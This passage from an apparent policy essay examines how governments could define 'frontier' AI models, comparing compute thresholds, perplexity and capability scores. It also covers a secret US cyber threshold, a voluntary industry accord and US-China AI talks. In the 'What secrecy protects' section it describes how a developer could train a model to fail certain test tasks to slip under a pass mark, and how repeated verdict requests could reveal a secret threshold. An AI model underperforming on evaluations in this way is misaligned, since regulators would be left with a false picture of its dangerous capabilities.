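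OpenAI has proposed something more ambitious, which is to base shared thresholds on *perplexity* together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *n* tokens, and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as it reads, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its progress on it.

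Perplexity would avoid some of the trouble with harnesses and cheating, because the model only has to read a passage and doesn't have to act. But companies would still need to use the same passages, make sure none of the models had seen them in training, and allow for differences in how models split text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 2^(−3000), so they predict it equally well. One splits it into 1,000 tokens, and its perplexity is 2^3, or 8. The other splits it into 1,500 tokens, and its perplexity is 2^2, or 4. A threshold that covered every model with a perplexity below 5 would cover only the second. The companies could fix this by all averaging over characters instead of tokens.

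A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure any particular danger. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if one was much better at hacking because its developer had trained it further on code. Companies could use perplexity to decide which models to examine more closely, but they would still need a cyber test to find out whether a model was dangerous, and they would have to agree on how to run that test too.

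## Do compute thresholds and capability tests pick out the same models, and for how long?

The six original invented models ranked in the same order on training compute and on the cyber test, but compute and capability rankings match less closely for real models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It says the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

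The table compares three rules on nine models. Two are the published compute thresholds, and the third is an invented pass mark of 145 on the ECI. All the compute figures are Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | ECI of 145 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | 147 | yes | yes | yes |
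| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150 | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | likely | 138 | yes | yes | no |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | 139 | yes | yes | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | 142 | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | confident | 129 | yes | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | 148 | no | no | yes |
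| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | likely | 146 | no | no | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | confident | 131 | no | no | no |

All three rules cover Grok 4, and none covers Gemma 3 27B. The 10^25 threshold and the pass mark also give the same result for GPT-5, but different results for the other six models. These models were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often the rules give different results, but they do show that moving the pass mark wouldn't help much. GPT-4.5 took about 65 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scores about 10 points lower. Both compute thresholds cover GPT-4.5 and leave out Kimi K2.5, whereas any pass mark low enough to cover GPT-4.5 would also cover Kimi K2.5.

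These classifications depend on uncertain estimates. Kimi K2.5 would pass 10^25 FLOP if its true compute were 1.7 times the estimate. Epoch AI's older list, which stops in mid-2025, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold rather than above it.

Epoch estimated the compute of some closed models on that older list from their benchmark scores. Comparing these estimates with capability scores is partly circular, because a model that does well on tests gets a high compute estimate. When Epoch tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

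The ECI is also only a stand-in for the tests a government would care about, and capability tests can disagree with each other. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra leads the general index with 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 has 167 and Astra has 164. A threshold of 165 would therefore cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version.

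Nobody outside the companies can compare compute thresholds with capability tests for most of the newest models, because their compute figures aren't public. For the models with figures, the match was better two years ago. A test pass mark of 124 would have sorted most of those released by July 2024 the same way as the 10^25 FLOP threshold. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B were above both cutoffs, while Claude 2, Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B were below both. Mistral Large was an exception, with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but a score of 121. The same pass mark would now cover Gemma 3 27B, which was trained with about a ninth of GPT-4's compute.

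### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each new GPT generation with about 100 times the compute of the one before. At that rate, the first stage of GPT-5's training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is about a fifteenth of that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

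The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pre-training, the long first run on general data, and post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use post-training compute, which led to reasoning models. Epoch estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

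On these estimates, a party with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 and leave out GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher. Epoch's figures are for the final training run. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so the ranking by compute depends on what the party counts.

Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large share of total compute. Further gains would then again require much more total compute. Compute thresholds and capability tests could therefore pick out the same models again for a while, at least among one company's models.

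### Why the match gets worse

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Distillation has a similar effect, because the smaller model gains abilities produced by another developer's compute or an earlier training run. Capability also depends increasingly on the compute a model uses while answering, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

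If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first took *C* FLOP takes

*C* / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. At a 3-fold fall, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. At a 6-fold fall, it takes 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

Published estimates of *r* vary a lot. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold in early 2025. The 6-fold rate is slightly above the top of the range for language models, so it works as a fast case.

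| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

The last column shows how long it takes for the compute needed for a given capability to fall from the American states' threshold to the EU's. It takes nearly four years in the slow case and just over one in the fast case.

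These are averages, and developers differ widely at any one time. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and have nearly the same ECI score, but Epoch estimates that the first took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the second 3.5 × 10^26. At 3-fold progress a year, a hundredfold gap would take more than four years to develop. A government that used one company's models to work out how much capability a given amount of compute produces could be badly wrong about another company's.

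### How many models each kind of rule will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. From its conservative to its aggressive scenario, the projections ranged from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. These totals exclude models made by further training an existing one.

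The count so far is much lower than the forecast. Epoch's published estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Claude Opus 4, which has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because many developers don't publish enough for Epoch to estimate their models' compute. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. So even among the models Epoch had examined, the true number could have been anywhere from about 33 to 55.

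*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models above compute thresholds to 2028 by estimating the world's stock of AI compute and dividing it among models in line with trends from 2017 to 2023. It finds that the number above any fixed threshold rises at an accelerating rate. A threshold that moves with the largest model gives a much steadier count.

| Relative threshold | Models covered each year (median) | Where the line would be if Grok 4 were the largest |
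|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest model | 7 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Within 1 order | 15 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Within 1.5 orders | 21 to 22 | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the middle row covers every model with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute. Kumar and Manning warn that their confidence intervals are wide. A steady count would help a regulator plan its staffing, but it wouldn't make compute thresholds and capability tests cover the same models. None of the three lines in the last column covers Kimi K2.5.

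Fixed capability thresholds also cover more models over time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it was the only model that had reached a score of 150. A year later, about 40 models in Epoch's data had reached it.

Epoch AI uses "frontier" to refer to both capability and training compute. Its "ECI frontier" means the best scores to date, but it defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released. GPT-5 had the best score at its release, but Epoch's estimates put it no higher than fifth by compute.

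### Many rules fit the same verdicts

Better data wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because no finite list of verdicts determines the rule behind it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. If that date is the start of 2027, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2027.

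A rule about models can have the same form. Suppose party C covers models above 10^26 FLOP if they come out before 2027, and models that score 70 or more on the cyber test if they come out later. Until the end of 2026, C covers the same models as A. A law that switched from compute to capability on a fixed date would work this way, so the rule is less contrived than it sounds.

Each of the next ten models can be covered or not, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of verdicts on them. For each set, some rule gives those verdicts and also matches all six agreed verdicts on models P to U. This would still be true if the parties had agreed on 100 models instead of six.

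Saul Kripke took the argument further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic says that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5. The person's past sums fit both functions, so they can't refute the sceptic. Quoting an instruction such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

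Goodman's argument supports the view that parties need a shared definition, since matching lists don't settle the next case. Kripke's argument supports it less, because a written definition can also be read in different ways. A and B could adopt the same sentence about "training compute" and later find that they had always differed about reward models. In Kripke's solution, we say that someone follows the rule for addition when their answers keep agreeing with other people's, and other people correct them when they go wrong. This suggests that governments with a shared text also need to keep comparing their verdicts on which models it covers.

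This has limited practical force. Goodman himself thought that people reasonably prefer predicates with a long record of successful use, such as "green". A and B can also ask each other about their rules, and would soon discover one as odd as C's. But compute and cyber scores are both ordinary measures, and the parties still disagreed about V and W.

### Agreeing until the next review

Governments could agree only about the models that appear before their next review, which might be a few dozen, rather than about every possible model. They could then adjust their thresholds. This leaves open how often they would have to meet.

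Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability took 10^26 FLOP. If the parties set their threshold at exactly that level, it will start to miss equally capable models almost immediately. If they set it lower by a factor of *m*, the threshold lasts for

12 × ln *m* / ln *r* months.

| Threshold | Lasts, at a 3-fold yearly fall | Lasts, at a 6-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (*m* = 2) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
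| 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP (*m* = 3) | 12 months | 7.4 months |
| 10^25 FLOP (*m* = 10) | 25 months | 15 months |

A yearly review therefore works only if the parties start with a threshold at a third of the compute in the slower case, or a sixth in the faster one, and act on the review promptly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full approval from Parliament. California's yearly recommendations still need the legislature to act on them.

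Even these intervals may be too long, because they assume an average developer. As a rough check, Epoch AI's figures since January 2026 put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI and six to seven months behind on its cyber version. If an open-weight model that catches up took much less compute, as Kimi K2.5 apparently did, a yearly review could come well after its release. A review every three or four months seems safer, with an extra one whenever a model reaches the agreed capability with clearly less compute than before.

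The parties would also have to review the capability test. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. A saturated test can still show that a model is above the cutoff, but it reveals little about how far above, and by then developers may have trained their models on similar questions.

### A definition that moves

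The definition itself could require regular reviews. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asks Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition in consultation with companies, base it on capabilities relevant to the risks, and update it regularly. The think tank argues that the 10^26 threshold never had a strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. The threshold will soon cover many models that pose no catastrophic risk, while efficient models with the same abilities as covered ones fall outside it.

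The proposal would fix the drift between compute and capability for any party that adopted it. It would also lose an advantage of compute thresholds, which let a developer know before training whether the law will cover its model.

The think tank wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to stay relatively small, but these aims may conflict. If many companies learn to build models that can attack power grids, a definition based on danger has to cover all of those models. A definition relative to the best models would keep the number down, but partly by dropping models that are still dangerous. For example, a rule covering every model within five points of the best ECI score would have included GPT-5.6 Terra in mid-August 2026, when Terra had 159 and the best score was 162. Once Astra scored 166, the rule would no longer have covered Terra.

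A changing definition also brings governments into agreement only if they adopt each change at the same time. The Center for Data Innovation expects legal definitions to diverge further and wants Congress to address that, but Congress can't update the EU's threshold. If the United States adopted each revision immediately and the EU took six months, they would disagree for those six months about every model between the old threshold and the new one. If the definition were revised every six months, their thresholds would always differ.

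## What happens when the definition is secret or missing?

Governments that revise their definitions at different times can at least read each other's current versions. But only a small circle can read the framework for frontier models that the United States completed in August 2026. An accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is public, but it doesn't say what a frontier model is.

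### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed by the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and for setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. It leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult several other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model is covered, or both. If it means only setting the threshold, the order doesn't specify who classifies individual models.

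Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence.

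So a developer can learn whether its model is covered without seeing the definition. If the developer of V asks and is told that V is covered, it knows what the government wants it to do with V, but not which of V's abilities mattered or whether a slightly weaker model would also have been covered. As hightechir observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, when the benchmark is classified, a developer can find out only by engaging with the government.

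The order also uses the category to expand access to AI, not only to guard against its risks. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A threshold for finding models that could help a hospital defend itself might reasonably be lower than one for finding models that are dangerous to release. Outsiders can't tell which purpose influenced the threshold more.

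### What the government has disclosed

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic.

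The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner said it was unclear who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an allied government couldn't check an American verdict by running its own tests before the model's release.

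This goes further than the order seems to require. The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the voluntary framework, and it directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The administration could have published the procedure, and perhaps a general description of the threshold, while keeping the test secret.

No public account names a model that the government has designated under the order. The best clue to the framework's coverage comes from people who told Politico that it would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. Semafor repeats their account. If they are right, the framework leaves out a Chinese model that matches P on every test. Another government with a rule based purely on capability would cover that model, so the two governments would disagree about it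 even if they used the same pass mark. The United States may have had little choice about leaving out foreign models, since their developers have little reason to volunteer.

Which models are covered also depends on who takes part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

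### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government restricted access to two companies' models while the agencies were still writing the framework. Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" federal ban, in the week before 16 June, on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. The shutdown also cut off customers who had built products on the models. The accounts differ on how much the government restricted, perhaps because they describe different stages of the same episode.

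The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed it would at first give the GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the long-term default. De Mooy describes a two-week limited rollout to roughly 100 approved organisations, and notes that nobody has published the criteria for approval.

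None of these accounts attributes either restriction to the NSA's threshold. The benchmark wasn't due until 1 August. The government used export controls against Anthropic and got OpenAI to comply through a request backed by pressure. The Congressional Research Service lists the Anthropic suspension among the administration's "other approaches", separate from the order. De Mooy sees both cases as part of the informal process that preceded the framework, and the Brennan Center thought the Fable 5 ban might preview how regulation would work. Officials may well have had the same worries in all these cases, but outsiders can't work out the threshold from the two restrictions.

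Five senators couldn't tell what standard the government was using either. On 3 August, they wrote to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, among others, to ask what standards determine whether a model is enough of a security risk to restrict. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

### Fair notice, briefed companies and appeals

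People should be able to find out what a rule requires before they act, a principle lawyers call fair notice. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model. She accepts that the government should review some models before release and keep some technical details secret, but she objects that the government hasn't published even the kinds of ability that lead to designation or the standard of evidence.

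She compares this with export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published limits on the length, in bits, of the key that scrambles a message, but kept its own methods of assessment classified. If the limit was, say, 56 bits, an exporter whose product used a 128-bit key could tell that the rule applied without knowing how American intelligence agencies broke codes.

The comparison is imperfect for AI because an engineer chooses an encryption key's length and knows it exactly, while a developer has to measure how well its model can hack, and the result depends on the harness and the scoring. A published limit of "70 on the cyber test" would also be of little use to a developer that couldn't run the test.

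De Mooy proposes a public screen, with the detailed tests behind it kept classified. The screen could use compute or a general description of capabilities, and developers would learn from it only whether to expect a review. If the government published a screen of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the developers of T and U would know they could ignore the framework, and the developer of S would know to expect a review that it would probably pass. De Mooy concedes that a compute screen would have the familiar weaknesses of compute thresholds, so she also wants the government to check for important changes after training.

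Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, fair notice may still matter, even though a company can't break a voluntary framework by accident and De Mooy herself says that the government lacks the statutory authority to force developers to hand over their models under the order. The government helps choose which firms get early access, which gives developers a commercial reason to participate, as hightechir points out. The Fable 5 episode also showed that the government had other ways to stop a release, which a developer would probably consider before refusing.

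Secrecy also helps the companies that the government has briefed. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. If the framework requires a particular kind of secure access to the model, a briefed company could prepare it during training. A competitor that learned of the requirement only when it asked for a verdict might need an extra month.

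A secret threshold also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. There is no evidence that the government has used the cyber threshold this way. But if it designated only one of two similar models, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting on a test result or on hostility to the company.

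A developer that thinks a verdict is wrong has no clear way to challenge it. The order says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. That sentence is standard and also appears in the September order on "super intelligence", so it doesn't show that the government particularly wanted to avoid appeals about AI. Companies can still sue under other laws, as Anthropic has done over the supply chain label. De Mooy wants the framework itself to provide a written explanation, a way to get a restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority. She also thinks a developer should be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

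Foreign governments are worse off than American developers, because the order gives them no way to ask whether a model is covered. A government that would hold back a model only if it could count on the United States to do the same has to guess whether the order covers it.

### What secrecy protects

The government has the most reason to keep the test tasks secret. Suppose V's score of 79 comes from a test with 100 tasks, 30 of which involve the same kind of software flaw, and V solves 25 of those. If its developer knew this, it could train V to fail at that kind of task, which would lower its score to 54. V would then be well below a pass mark of 70, although it could still break into computers in every other way it could before.

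Semafor makes a different argument for secrecy. It doubts that any test can certify a model as safe, and argues that the framework's real use is to give the American government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with cyber attacks and defence, so the government would want to keep the results private anyway. This is a good reason for a state to test models in secret, but it doesn't give other states a good reason to rely on the results, because a government that finds a useful new method of attack in P may prefer not to warn its partners.

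Keeping the pass mark secret protects less than keeping the tasks secret. A developer that had built a good imitation of the test could submit versions of a model with different scores. If the pass mark is a whole number from 1 to 100, each verdict could rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, so seven verdicts would be enough to find the mark, since 2^7 is 128. The text of the order doesn't limit how often a developer can ask for a verdict, though the unpublished framework might.

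The government could also keep its tasks and pass mark secret but publish its verdicts. De Mooy favours something close to this. She would let the government classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Partners could still learn something about the rule from the published verdicts. Suppose party B in the invented example kept its pass mark secret, but others could estimate the models' cyber scores fairly well. The table shows what they could work out about the pass mark as B published more verdicts.

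| Verdicts that B has published | Possible pass marks |
|---|---|
| P (88) is covered | 88 or lower |
| S (55) is not covered | 56 to 88 |
| V (79) is covered | 56 to 79 |
| W (62) is not covered | 63 to 79 |
| R (74) is covered | 63 to 74 |

After five verdicts, A could predict B's verdict on most new models and would be unsure only about those that scored from 63 to 73. B would have revealed its approximate pass mark but none of its test tasks, so a developer still wouldn't know which skills to hide.

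This works only if B also discloses which models it has judged *not* to be covered. If B published only the names of covered models, A would learn only that the pass mark was 74 or lower. It couldn't tell whether B had tested W and cleared it or had never seen W. Either would be quite possible under a voluntary framework like the American one.

The United States is now publishing less about its tests. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. The center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to "major new models" before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency either.

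Secrecy can also hide that a rule is unfinished. Semafor suspects that the government isn't concealing much, because the science of testing these models is still immature. Outsiders can't tell a precise secret threshold from a vague one, or from officials deciding case by case.

### An accord without a definition

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The long quotation in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model.

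Each company promised to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
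- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

(Alignment means roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

The companies could agree on this without a definition because they know which companies have signed. Google, for example, has signed, so it doesn't need to work out whether it is a frontier developer. Read literally, the promise to monitor covers all of each company's models, because it refers to "models" rather than "frontier models". The other promises are about committees, teams and auditors, which a company can appoint without classifying its models.

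The promises also don't depend much on what the other companies do. A company might lose its market to a competitor if it held back a model for months, but it doesn't run the same risk by hiring an auditor when the competitor hasn't. The Accord says that the controls matter whether or not anyone requires them. So the Accord is evidence that companies can agree on fairly cheap organisational measures without a definition, but only weak evidence that they could agree on expensive ones.

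In early December the companies met administration officials and set some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a first board committee meeting to review compliance |

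The companies can meet all of these dates without agreeing on which models are frontier. They will have more difficulty when the auditors start work. The Accord asks an auditor to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company largely decides what it intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

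Suppose one company monitors every model it trains, while another monitors only those above 10^26 FLOP. If the second company trained V, which is very good at hacking but took only 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, its controls would not cover it. Its auditor could still report that the controls were operating as intended. Both companies would pass their audits, and customers might reasonably think that the two had done the same thing. A minimum standard could prevent this if it specified which models the controls had to cover. The Reuters report doesn't make clear whether the companies will write one standard together or six separate ones.

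The missing definition matters more for companies that didn't sign. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If critics said one of these companies should adopt the controls, it could reply that it has no frontier models, and nothing in the Accord would settle the matter. It's also unclear whether the phrase "training and deploying" includes a company that trains a very capable model but uses it only internally.

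Law firms have described the Accord's reach differently. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) says that the Accord doesn't limit the measures to the signatories. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the controls don't appear to apply to the broader industry, and mentions commentators who question how strict and clear the controls are. Both descriptions are defensible because the Accord says what every frontier company should do, but only six have promised to do it.

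Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". Like the constitutions Sunstein discussed, it relies on an abstract phrase, but it sets up no court to interpret it. Arnold & Porter thinks American courts and regulators might still get involved, by treating a broken promise as a deceptive practice or the controls as a sign of what reasonable care requires. A court that held a company outside the Accord to the controls would have to decide whether it had a frontier model, perhaps with little help from the text.

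The Accord says it may make sense to turn the four measures into law over time. The signatories could do without a definition, but legislators would need one, because a law has to cover companies that never agreed to it. They couldn't simply use the June order's threshold, because it is secret and concerns only cyber abilities, while the Accord also mentions biological and chemical threats.

### The definition of "super intelligence"

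On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for something far more capable than people. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which probably includes a program that predicts which emails are spam.

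The order changed the word but not what it covers. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reaches the same conclusion. Nobody's legal duties changed, because existing statutes and contracts still use the old word.

This may not last. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section is about frontier systems that "do much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, a description that doesn't really fit a spam filter. The adviser also had to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing one for AI. If Congress replaced the existing definition with a narrower one, laws written for AI in general might stop applying to ordinary systems.

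No proposed definition appears to have become public by the 28 November deadline. Arnold & Porter notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. On the day of the deadline, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports that he didn't explain for whom or how. So far, the administration has put more visible effort into promoting the term than into defining it.

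A definition might still come from elsewhere in the government. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the start of February 2027, but Crowell & Moring mentions no requirement that it define a frontier model.

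### A dialogue with two names

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they use different names for the talks. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American government said both sides had agreed to the new term, while the Chinese government said only that it valued the American use of it.

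The difference in names is probably harmless for now. Under the American order of 29 September, "super intelligence" means AI, so both names describe talks about the same technology. If Congress later limited the term to frontier systems, American officials might think the talks excluded ordinary AI, while Chinese officials might not. They could resolve this by agreeing on an agenda for each meeting. Talks also require much less agreement than a joint promise to withhold models. Such a promise may not come soon, because Trump's science adviser opposed new international structures that could constrain innovation. According to Mondaq, he told the United Nations Security Council two days before the announcement that governments should avoid them.

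The incident channel needs more of a common understanding, because each government has to decide which events to report. Suppose the United States reports every break-in by an AI agent, while China reports only those that disrupt a public service. If each country had ten break-ins in a year, and two of them disrupted a service, the United States would make ten reports and China two. If American officials assumed that China was using their rule, and had other evidence of the remaining eight, they might conclude that China was hiding them. China would think it had reported everything it was supposed to. The two governments could avoid this by telling each other what they count as an incident, even if neither changed its rule.

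## What did arms control treaties do about disputed definitions?

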